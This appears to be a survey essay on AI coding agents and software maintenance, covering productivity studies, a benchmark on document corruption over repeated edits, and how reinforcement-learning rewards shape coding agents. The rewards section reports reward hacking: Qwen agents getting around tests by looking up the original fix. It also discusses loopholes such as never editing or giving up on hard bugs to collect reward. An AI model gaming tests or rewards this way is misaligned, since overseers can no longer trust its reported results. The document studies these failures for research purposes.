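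*Evolving with AI* analyzed two years of editor logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote substantially more code but also deleted significantly more. Deleting code can be a sign of wasted work or of good maintenance, and the totals don't show which it was.

### Testing and review

Adopting agents could also change how people work. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (ESEM 2026), Awan followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agent activity.

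Testing improved modestly on all three of Awan's measures, which should help later maintainers. The largest effect was on pull request descriptions, which became 77 percent longer. Longer descriptions may help reviewers, but length alone is a weak measure of usefulness.

Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient after developers began working with agents. They also changed in the same way in the projects without agents, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. A researcher who only compared reviews before and after adoption would probably have attributed it to the agents.

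### When upkeep cancels the gain

Most of these studies follow projects for only a few months after adoption, and some drawbacks may take longer to appear. In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, James Shore argues that an agent that only speeds up writing code will eventually leave a team no faster than before. His model counts bug fixes, clean-up and dependency upgrades as maintenance, but not new features. It assumes that each month spent writing code creates 10 days of maintenance in the next year and 5 days in each year after that.

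With 22 working days in a month, a new team spends more than half its time on upkeep by month 31. Suppose that in month 36 the team adopts an agent that doubles the amount of code it writes per day, while each piece of code needs as much upkeep as before. The table measures new code in the months it would take to write without the agent.

| Months since adoption | Team's time left for new code | New code per month, with the agent | New code per month, had it not adopted |
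|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 47% | | 0.47 |
| 0 | 46% | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 34% | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 19 | 23% | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 11% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

After 19 months, the team has only 23 percent of its time left for new code. Working at double speed, it produces about as much as it did before adoption, so maintenance has cancelled the gain. About four years after adoption, its monthly output falls below what it would have been without the agent. On Shore's graph, this second point is at month 86, 50 months after adoption, although it is labeled 40.

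Shore calls the second point "net negative", but the team has still written more code in total than it would have without the agent, and in this model its total never falls behind. Each month's worth of code more than a year old takes 5 working days a year to maintain. A year has 264 working days, so the team can maintain at most 52.8 months' worth. Doubling its writing speed gets the team to that limit sooner but doesn't raise it.

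The outcome is worse if the agent's code also needs twice as much upkeep. Shore finds that the gain then disappears after about five months. The gain in the Cursor study lasted only two months, so accumulated upkeep is unlikely to be the main reason it faded.

The 19-month figure depends on Shore's inputs, which are illustrative estimates. The model also assumes that code stays in use forever. In the IBM mainframe data described earlier, most applications were retired early, and a retired program no longer needs maintenance.

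The main reply to Shore's argument is that agents may also reduce maintenance time, a possibility Shore raises at the end of the essay. If the agent halved the time needed to maintain all the team's code, old and new, the team would still be writing about 0.93 months' worth of new code per month after 19 months, twice its rate before adoption. The maximum amount of code the team could maintain would also double.

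Meta's refactoring system and Google's migrations suggest that agents can already reduce the effort of some routine upkeep. But in the open-source projects that Rahman and colleagues followed through 2025, people still made about 88 percent of the later changes to code that agents had written.

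## Keeping documents intact over many edits

Counts of commits, warnings and complexity don't show whether an agent preserved the parts of a file it wasn't supposed to change. Tests can show this for code, but recipes and accounts have no tests. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures it with DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research benchmark covering 52 kinds of professional document, including Python code, accounting ledgers, subtitles, sheet music and crystal structures.

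### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage

The benchmark has 310 work environments. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, 5 to 10 editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't need. Every task comes with a second instruction that reverses it. Carrying out both perfectly restores the original document, so nobody has to write a reference answer.

Each edit and its reversal make one round trip, or two interactions. The model starts a new session for each interaction, receives the current files and writes out the new ones. The main experiment chains ten round trips, reusing tasks where an environment has fewer than ten. If *s₀* is the original document and *sₙ* is the document after *n* round trips, the reconstruction score is:

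> RS@2n = similarity between s₀ and sₙ, from 0 to 1

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each kind of document that compares content and ignores harmless differences. A recipe's score is based 40 percent on ingredients, 40 percent on steps and 20 percent on tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score.

### A ledger that loses a line

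Suppose a charity keeps this ledger:

```
03-02  Travel    Train to Boston        84.00
03-05  Supplies  Printer paper          12.50
03-09  Travel    Taxi to venue          23.00
03-11  Food      Pizza for volunteers   61.00
03-15  Supplies  Name badges            18.50
```

A model has to split the ledger into one file per category, then merge the files back in date order. While splitting, it leaves out the taxi entry. The table shows the ledger over three round trips, with a simplified score equal to the share of original entries that come back intact.

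| Round trip | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Split by category, then merge | The taxi disappears | 0.8 |
| Convert to euros, then back to dollars | All four remaining entries survive | 0.8 |
| Change to another accounting format, then back | The name badges now cost 81.50 | 0.6 |

The model made no mistake in the second round trip, but it couldn't restore the taxi entry because the entry was already missing from its input. The four tidy entries look like a complete ledger, so someone would have to compare them with the original or a bank statement to notice that 23 dollars of spending was missing.

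### What happened over 20 interactions

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table gives some of their reconstruction scores as percentages. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
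| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models lost an average of 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short test can miss large differences between models.

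Laban and colleagues describe the 25 points as 25 percent of the document's content. This is imprecise, because the score is weighted and one wrong number can lower it by more than that number's share of the text.

The damage is also uneven across runs, which the average doesn't show. Critical failures account for at least 80 percent of every model's losses. About half of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had no critical failures, while the other half lost roughly 53 points to them on average (the published average of 26.6 points per run, divided by the share of runs affected). A user who spot-checked a few edits could easily see only good ones.

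Better models also made errors that are harder to notice. Laban and colleagues counted the entries, ingredients or other elements in each document to separate missing content from altered content. Missing content, like the lost taxi, accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the damage for weak models such as GPT-4o, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Most of the damage from these stronger models was altered content, like the wrong price for name badges.

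### Code, prose and other formats

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a kind of document if it still scores at least 98 percent after 20 interactions. Python was by far the safest format, with 17 of the 19 models ready for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready for only 11 of the 52 kinds.

Other kinds of code and configuration file didn't share all of Python's advantage. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, the average scores were:

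| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 97.3% |
| Code and configuration | 95.6% |
| Creative and media | 94.4% |
| Structured records | 91.5% |
| Everyday documents | 89.9% |

GPT-5.2 tended to preserve repetitive documents better and ordinary prose worse, though both effects were small. Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local changes to text. Images fared much worse. In a small trial with six photographs, none of the nine image models scored above 31 percent after 20 interactions.

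If models rarely lose code when they rewrite a short Python file, careless copying is probably not the main cause of the regressions on coding benchmarks. This fits SWE-Milestone, where a model classified most of the recorded failures as faulty logic. The Python result also suggests that training on code hasn't made models bad at preserving it. Laban and colleagues point out that models tend to do best in fields where a program can check the answer, which are also the easiest fields to train on.

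### Document length, distracting files and tools

Longer documents degraded more, and the gap widened as edits accumulated. After two interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 percent on 1,000-token documents and 90.1 percent on 10,000-token documents. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4 and 59.9 percent. Each size had only five documents, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

The harm from the unneeded files also grew with the number of interactions. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20.

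Documents continued to degrade in runs much longer than the main experiment. GPT-5.4's score had fallen to 58.7 percent by 100 interactions, although the decline had slowed by then. Part of the slowdown may come from repeating tasks. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 percent after repeating the same round trip ten times, but 66.9 percent when the tasks varied.

In the most disputed result, four GPT models all did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them a simple harness with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and running Python. They lost about 6 points on average, though GPT-5.4 lost only 3.

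The programmer Simon Willison objected to this test in *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper. The harness had no command for replacing or inserting text, so a model had to output the whole file again unless it wrote its own editing program. Willison called this "just round-tripping with an extra step".

The objection is fair for small edits. Most coding agents have a search-and-replace command, which can't accidentally change text outside the passage it replaces. But it would help less with the tasks in DELEGATE-52, which deliberately reorganise documents. To split a ledger, for example, an agent has to move every entry. A tool that moved lines without retyping them would be more useful, and a commenter in the same Hacker News discussion asked for one after seeing Claude Code lose comments while moving functions between files.

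GPT-5.4 could have moved text with Python, and it ran code in about half of its edits. To find out whether running code protected the documents, researchers would need to score those edits separately from the ones where it rewrote files directly. For now, the test shows that a basic set of tools isn't enough, but it provides little evidence about a good coding harness.

### Whether reversing edits is a fair test

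A round trip can't show which of its two edits caused the damage. Reversing an edit may be harder than making it, because the reversal has to restore details that an ordinary user wouldn't ask for. For example, if a task changes the order of a document's sections, the model also has to record the old order in a separate file so it can restore that order later. If the reversal causes most of the errors, the scores overstate the damage from normal work.

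The tasks also change documents more drastically than most maintenance does. Laban and colleagues required each task to transform the existing content, so the results don't show that 20 small corrections would ruin a quarter of a document.

Other features of the method make models look better than they are. A model that returned the document unchanged would score 100 percent, whereas an agent that changes nothing on SWE-bench scores zero. To check whether models were avoiding the work, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 edits. It judged that the models had at least partly attempted 93.8 percent of them but had left out some of the task in 16.7 percent. Incomplete edits are easier to reverse, so they probably raised the scores.

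Errors could also cancel out. A model might drop a heading in one step and restore it in the next because the document obviously needs one. The published figures suggest this happens, but not often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses added up to 22.2 points per run, but it finished only 19.1 points below a perfect score, so it regained about 3 points. Errors more often caused further trouble. Some later tasks became impossible because the content they needed was gone, much as inherited test failures spoiled later work in SWE-Maintain.

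In DELEGATE-52, nobody checks the documents between edits, which is its biggest difference from real use. Microsoft's follow-up to the paper, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure whether users get what they need. It argues that automatic checks, better tools and human oversight can limit the damage in production systems, but gives no figures for how much these help.

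Automatic checks may be hard to get right. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely damaged documents matched the originals. When the two were of similar length, its ratings correlated only 0.47 with the benchmark's scores. Some of the disagreement may be about how much each error matters, but language models also tended to give high ratings to documents that looked right despite serious errors.

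In *The discussion about a paper on what happens when you leave document maintenance...*, Morishige (2026) suggests the simpler protection of storing source material where the model can't change it and rebuilding the working document from it every 5 to 10 rounds. Morishige hasn't tested the idea, but it should stop old errors from accumulating if the rebuilding is accurate.

DELEGATE-52 also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would do better. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested nine people and six coding agents on a related task, correcting the formatting of objects in Word documents. The people got every required setting right in 42.5 percent of tasks, compared with 60.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores cover only the requested change, not the rest of the document, but they show that people also make many mistakes in this kind of work.

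### Testing preservation without reversing edits

The 25-point loss probably no longer describes the best models. The newest models in DELEGATE-52 date from early 2026, and scores on it were rising fast. The version of GPT-4o that Laban and colleagues tested scored 14.7 percent, and GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later, scored 71.5 percent.

More recent benchmarks test preservation directly. *DocOps* (2026) has 210 tasks on documents in their native file formats, and agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of more steps or preserve more of a document's structure.

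*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) presents OfficeEditBench, which has 170 tasks on spreadsheets, slides and text documents. For each task, a program checks whether the agent made every required update and whether it left protected content alone. Checking these separately avoids both the reversal and the loophole for agents that do nothing. Wu and Wu tested three products, including OpenAI's Codex with a model labelled GPT-6 Sol.

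| Codex's results | Easy (50 tasks) | Medium (70 tasks) | Hard (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made every required update | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| Also left all protected content intact | 42 | 44 | 0 |

On the easy tasks, all eight failures had the same small fault, a hidden worksheet that had become visible. On the medium tasks, Codex missed a required update 21 times, but damaged protected content in only 5 of the 49 files where it made every update. Incomplete work was therefore a bigger problem than collateral damage, as it was in ChainSWE's bug fixes.

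Each hard task involves a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document that have to agree with one another. None of the three products fully completed any of these tasks. Codex averaged 44 out of 100 for required updates and 80 for preservation. Untouched files would have scored 100 for preservation, so the 80 is less impressive than it looks.

These results are less certain than they appear from the counts. No human reviewers confirmed the verdicts, and the checks can reject legitimate alternatives, such as different wording. The hard tasks also draw on only four sets of source material, so one recurring difficulty could affect many tasks.

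Some of the individual errors would matter to anyone maintaining the files. According to the person who ran the tests, WorkBuddy, another of the products, replaced a formula for an average with its current value. In simplified form:

```
=AVERAGE(B2:B13)     # before: follows the data
41.7                 # after: correct until the data changes
```

In another task, WorkBuddy had to change a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance. It made the change but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice. The new sentence reads well, and a reviewer who checked only the deadline would have approved it.

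## What training rewards

Coding agents learn from rewards that often leave out the same things as benchmark scores. It is hard to show that this has shaped today's agents, but several research groups have changed the reward and measured the effect.

### How an agent earns a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, gets a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the most. *SWE-Master* (2026) and *Li²SAO* (2026) both use a reward that works like scoring on SWE-bench:

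1. The agent works on an issue and submits a patch.
2. The training program applies the patch to a fresh copy of the original code.
3. It restores the protected test files, so the agent gains nothing by editing them.
4. It runs the tests and pays 1 if they all pass, and 0 otherwise.

SWE-Master gives a correct patch half the full reward if the agent ran out of time or steps before submitting it. Without this rule, about 20 percent of early attempts reached one of these limits and received no reward, although 24.3 percent of those had already fixed the issue. Some of the agents had kept writing and revising their own tests.

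The training program then compares several attempts at the same task:

> advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the other attempts

Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt at a task gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, also covers reward signals based on test coverage, execution traces and people's preferences.

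### Two patches with the same reward

Suppose an online shop wants free shipping on orders of $100 or more, both at checkout and on the invoice.

```
# Patch A: one shared rule
shipping(total): return 0 if total >= 100 else 8
checkout(total): return total + shipping(total)
invoice(total):  return total + shipping(total)

# Patch B: the rule written twice
checkout(total): return total + (0 if total >= 100 else 8)
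invoice(total):  return total + (0 if total >= 100 else 8)
```

Both patches pass the tests and earn a reward of 1. The next task is to raise the threshold to $150, and an agent that starts from patch B may change one copy of the threshold and miss the other.

To reward the better design, a developer could run the next task four times from each passing patch and add the average result to the first reward. Suppose the agent succeeds three times out of four from patch A and once from patch B. With four attempts at the first task, the rewards would be:

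| Attempt at the first task | Reward, first task only | Advantage | Reward with the next task | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 1 | +0.33 | 1.75 | +0.75 |
| Patch A again | 1 | +0.33 | 1.75 | +0.75 |
| Patch B | 1 | +0.33 | 1.25 | +0.08 |
| A patch that fails | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.58 |

The first reward encourages both designs equally. The second encourages patch A nine times as strongly as patch B.

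This adds 12 runs to the original four, so it uses about four times as much computing if the tasks are equally long. Running the next task only once from each patch would use less computing but give much noisier results. With these success rates, a given copy of patch A would score higher than patch B only 56 percent of the time, and most of the other comparisons would be ties.

Assigning credit correctly is also hard. If the next task fails, the cause could be the first patch or a new mistake. The extra reward applies to every step of the first session, although only the decision to write the rule twice mattered. The result also depends on which task comes next. If the shop had wanted to change shipping on the invoice alone, patch B would have been just as easy to work with.

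### Training tasks that always need a change

SWE-Master's training data comes from four public collections, including SWE-rebench, which covers more than 1,400 repositories. As on SWE-bench, an empty patch gets a reward of zero on these tasks. Before reinforcement learning, SWE-Master trained its model to imitate successful attempts and discarded every attempt with a reward of zero. These examples therefore included none of an agent correctly leaving the code unchanged.

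The reward can also fail to reflect damage to existing behaviour. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) explains that SWE-rebench and another collection, Scale-SWE, check only two fixed lists of tests, so an agent can break any other test without losing reward. The paper compares an agent trained with the original tests to one trained with stronger tests, using 4,889 tasks for each. The results suggest that what agents learn from the original tests transfers less well to new tasks.

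Gloaguen and colleagues think agents' needless edits in FixedBench probably come from training dominated by tasks that require a change. Chen and colleagues conjecture that differences between providers' rankings on SWE-CI reflect the providers' training strategies. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group tested theirs by training a model.

Other causes are possible. Instructions had a large effect in FixedBench, and models learn from public code histories, which mostly record changes people made rather than changes they rightly decided against. A direct test would train two copies of the same model and include some issues that need no change in only one copy's training.

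### What the Qwen Team says about its rewards

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes several rewards that Alibaba's Qwen developers have used. For ordinary coding tasks, they rely on fail-to-pass tests.

Their agents learned to get around these tests, for example by looking up the original fix. The developers responded by monitoring each attempt and penalising suspicious behaviour. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

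| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the model that cheated more.

The Qwen Team also trained on feedback from engineers at the company, using 125,528 sessions with a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply as positive, neutral or negative. Training on these labels raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for ordinary training on the sessions. Such feedback could help with maintenance, because a user can reject an unwanted edit even if it passes every test.

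Many of these experiments used internal versions of the models, so they don't show how much each reward contributed to the released ones.

### Rewarding small edits

The best evidence that test-based rewards can encourage unnecessary changes comes from *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026). Ke, Zhang and colleagues trained small models to repair short programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips. To create the training data, they had a model add bugs to correct code, producing 10,242 faulty Python programs and 11,200 faulty Verilog programs.

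One version of the training rewarded only working repairs. The other also took the size of the edit into account:

> reward = 1 − β × penalty if the repair works, and 0 otherwise

The penalty ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for repairs that change more than the other working attempts do. It applies only when enough of the attempts work. A repair counts as small if it changes no more than the reference repair does. The results are for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters.

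| Training | Python, working | Python, working and small | Verilog, working | Verilog, working and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for working repairs | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for working, small repairs | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training on correctness alone produced more working repairs but far fewer small ones. Adding the penalty fixed this without reducing the success rate. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter model lost 1.5 points on Python compared with correctness-only training but gained 4.7 on Verilog.

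The penalty has to be mild. In the best Python setting, the penalty weight β was 0.05, so a working repair always received a reward of at least 0.95. When β was raised to 0.25, the success rate fell from 91.2 to 88.8 percent.

These models repaired single functions, where rewriting everything is easy. The effect may be weaker for agents that edit large codebases with search-and-replace commands.

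Zhu and colleagues used a harsher reward. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 4,141 faulty programs, with this rule:

> reward = 0.1 − excess if the repair works, and −0.2 otherwise

The excess is the share of the code that the repair changes, minus the share that the reference repair changes. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, this reward cut the average excess from 0.189 to 0.050 on types of bug that weren't in the training data. The share of repairs that worked rose from 73.5 to 78.2 percent. The model's score on a general coding benchmark barely changed, from 32.6 to 33.2 percent.

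The behavior carried over to real Java bugs, where the trained model's average excess was 0.060, compared with 0.114 for the untrained model. Its success rate fell slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 percent. Both rates are too low to show how a capable agent would behave.

Under this rule, a working repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a broken one. That may be reasonable when researchers have planted a tiny bug, but in a real project, a good fix can be much larger than the developers' patch.

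A model can also earn more than 0.1 by changing less than the reference does, which could reward a special case for "2KB" over a solution that handles every unit. In ChainSWE, incomplete fixes caused more later failures than excessive edits did, so a strong preference for small patches could make agents worse at maintenance.

Neither group's training data included programs that already worked. Zhu and colleagues' rule would give an agent a higher reward for leaving such a program alone than for making a harmless but unnecessary edit. Adding these programs to the training data would be a simple way to test whether training can reduce action bias.

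Goel and colleagues suggest removing unneeded code from successful attempts before a model learns to imitate them. Developers have the scoring tests during training, which should make the removal more accurate than in ordinary use. But it would still delete useful code that no test covers.

### Rewarding code quality

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) averages a score from unit tests with one from static analysis. To assess maintainability, it checks for type errors, unreachable code and incorrect function signatures. Its maintainability tasks come from APPS, a collection of programming problems.

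*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) also adds quality measures to the reward and reports that this produces better code than the same training without them. Both papers are about generating programs, so they provide little evidence about maintaining an existing codebase.

Zhu and colleagues tried adding cognitive complexity to their reward for small edits:

| Reward | Working repairs | Average excess | Average complexity added |
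|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |
| Edit size and complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |

The reward that included complexity led to the most complex code, so including a metric in the reward doesn't guarantee that the metric will improve. Zhu and colleagues suggest this happened because the complexity measure is too coarse for small repairs.

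Agents could also improve a metric without improving the code, for example by splitting functions just to lower SlopCodeBench's erosion score. Similarly, an agent can get past type checks by declaring that a value may be of any type.

Language-model judges can assess more than a static metric can. *Orchard* (2026) uses a judge to score seven aspects of an attempt. Making a small fix that addresses the root cause counts for 15 percent of the score, and running the project's existing tests counts for 12 percent. Most of the rest depends on how well the agent tested its own work. Scores rose during training, but the agent was being trained to raise this judge's scores, so the increase isn't independent evidence of better maintenance.

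*SWE-TRACE* (2026) goes further and has an agent write criteria for each issue, which can include limits on what to edit and properties that the patch must preserve. This could reward care that the tests don't measure, but only if the criteria are good. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) uses similar criteria to choose between patches, and found that some were redundant or too specific. It leaves their use as a training reward to future work.

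When the Qwen Team trained agents to build web pages, judges that were given only the code and static screenshots scored longer code higher, and the agents exploited this by writing more and more of it. A judge that was given recordings of the page in use avoided the problem. Maintainability is harder to check with a recording, because the best way to demonstrate it is to change the code later.

### Giving partial credit for preservation

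Some rewards pay separately for keeping old tests passing. *CROCODIL* (2026), which trains models to edit functions, uses this formula for the part of the reward that comes from running the code:

> reward = 0.2 if the code builds + 0.4 × share of old tests passed + 0.4 × share of new tests passed

If the original function builds, the formula gives these results:

| Edit | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
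| Adds half of the new behaviour and breaks nothing | 0.8 |
| Adds all the new behaviour but breaks half the old tests | 0.8 |
| Adds all the new behaviour and breaks nothing | 1.0 |
| Stops the code from building | 0 |

A weak model that often breaks the build could get a higher reward by changing nothing, even though every task needs a change. The formula also scores a harmless but unfinished edit no higher than a complete one that breaks half the old tests. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) similarly rewards the share of old tests that still pass, so an empty patch would receive that reward in full.

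Rewarding an agent for the share of all tests that pass creates a different imbalance. If a project has 995 passing tests and 5 failing ones, fixing all 5 raises the reward by only 0.005, while breaking 50 lowers it by 0.05. On a set of real patches, *CodeLift* (2026) found that a net loss of passing tests changed this reward 3.7 times as much, on average, as a net gain did. CodeLift's own reward rule reduced the ratio to 1.08.

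The more balanced rule gives agents more reason to attempt a fix, but it also reduces the relative penalty for regressions. A stricter option is to give partial credit for new behaviour only when no old test breaks. An empty patch would then earn nothing, but one unreliable test could leave a good patch with no reward.

Another approach is to state clearly what the agent should preserve. The 1,000 repository tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) have expert-written specifications that include what must remain unchanged. About half have extra hidden tests of existing behaviour.

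### Training on sequences of changes

*WEAVE* (2026) trains agents on tasks made up of several real pull requests that depend on one another. Rewarding the agent only when it completed every pull request in a task improved a 4-billion-parameter model by at most 0.7 points on any measure, because most attempts earned zero and there was usually no difference in reward to learn from.

A reward for each new test that passed produced about half as much improvement as WEAVE's full reward. But it also gave credit for later tests when the earlier changes they depended on were wrong.

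The full reward also includes a penalty for regressions. Removing it had almost no effect on how many tasks the model solved, but the share of old tests that broke rose from 1.8 to 4.7 percent. This is good evidence that a reward can help preserve existing behavior with little effect on the number of tasks solved. But a developer who tuned the reward by resolve rate alone would see no reason to keep the penalty.

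SWE-CI's EvoScore could also serve as a reward for sequences, but agents that can read the final tests from the start would mostly learn to plan for known requirements.

Training on longer tasks doesn't necessarily prepare agents for maintenance. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) turns existing projects into tasks where agents build the whole program from scratch. Training on these tasks raised a model's score by 22.6 points on a benchmark of the same kind of work and by an average of 8.5 points across five benchmarks. The agents may learn to organise a large program, but the tasks don't require them to preserve a program that people already use.

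### Paying agents to leave code alone

*Turbo Harness* (2026) lets a model either propose changes to another agent's harness or reply that no patch is needed. If the model declines to make changes, it receives the unchanged harness's reward minus 0.05. A pointless edit therefore still earns slightly more than no edit, so a reward for maintenance should probably put the small penalty on editing instead.

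Rewarding inaction also creates a loophole. Suppose 30 percent of training issues need no change, the agent can fix 40 percent of the real bugs, and every correct response earns a reward of 1.

| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always edit | 0.28 |
| Never edit | 0.30 |
| Edit only when there is a real bug | 0.58 |

An agent that can't tell the two kinds of issue apart would earn the most reward by never editing. Comparing attempts at the same task reduces this problem, because an attempt that fixes the bug earns more than one that declines. But if no attempt fixes the bug, they all earn zero, including those that decline. The agent could then learn to give up on hard bugs, much as agents often gave up on the partly fixed code in FixedBench.

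Gloaguen and colleagues argue that training should reward verification as well as patches. For example, training could reward an agent for declining to write a patch only if it also submits a test for the reported bug. The test would have to pass on the current code and fail on the version from before the fix, so an agent couldn't earn the reward with a test that checks nothing.
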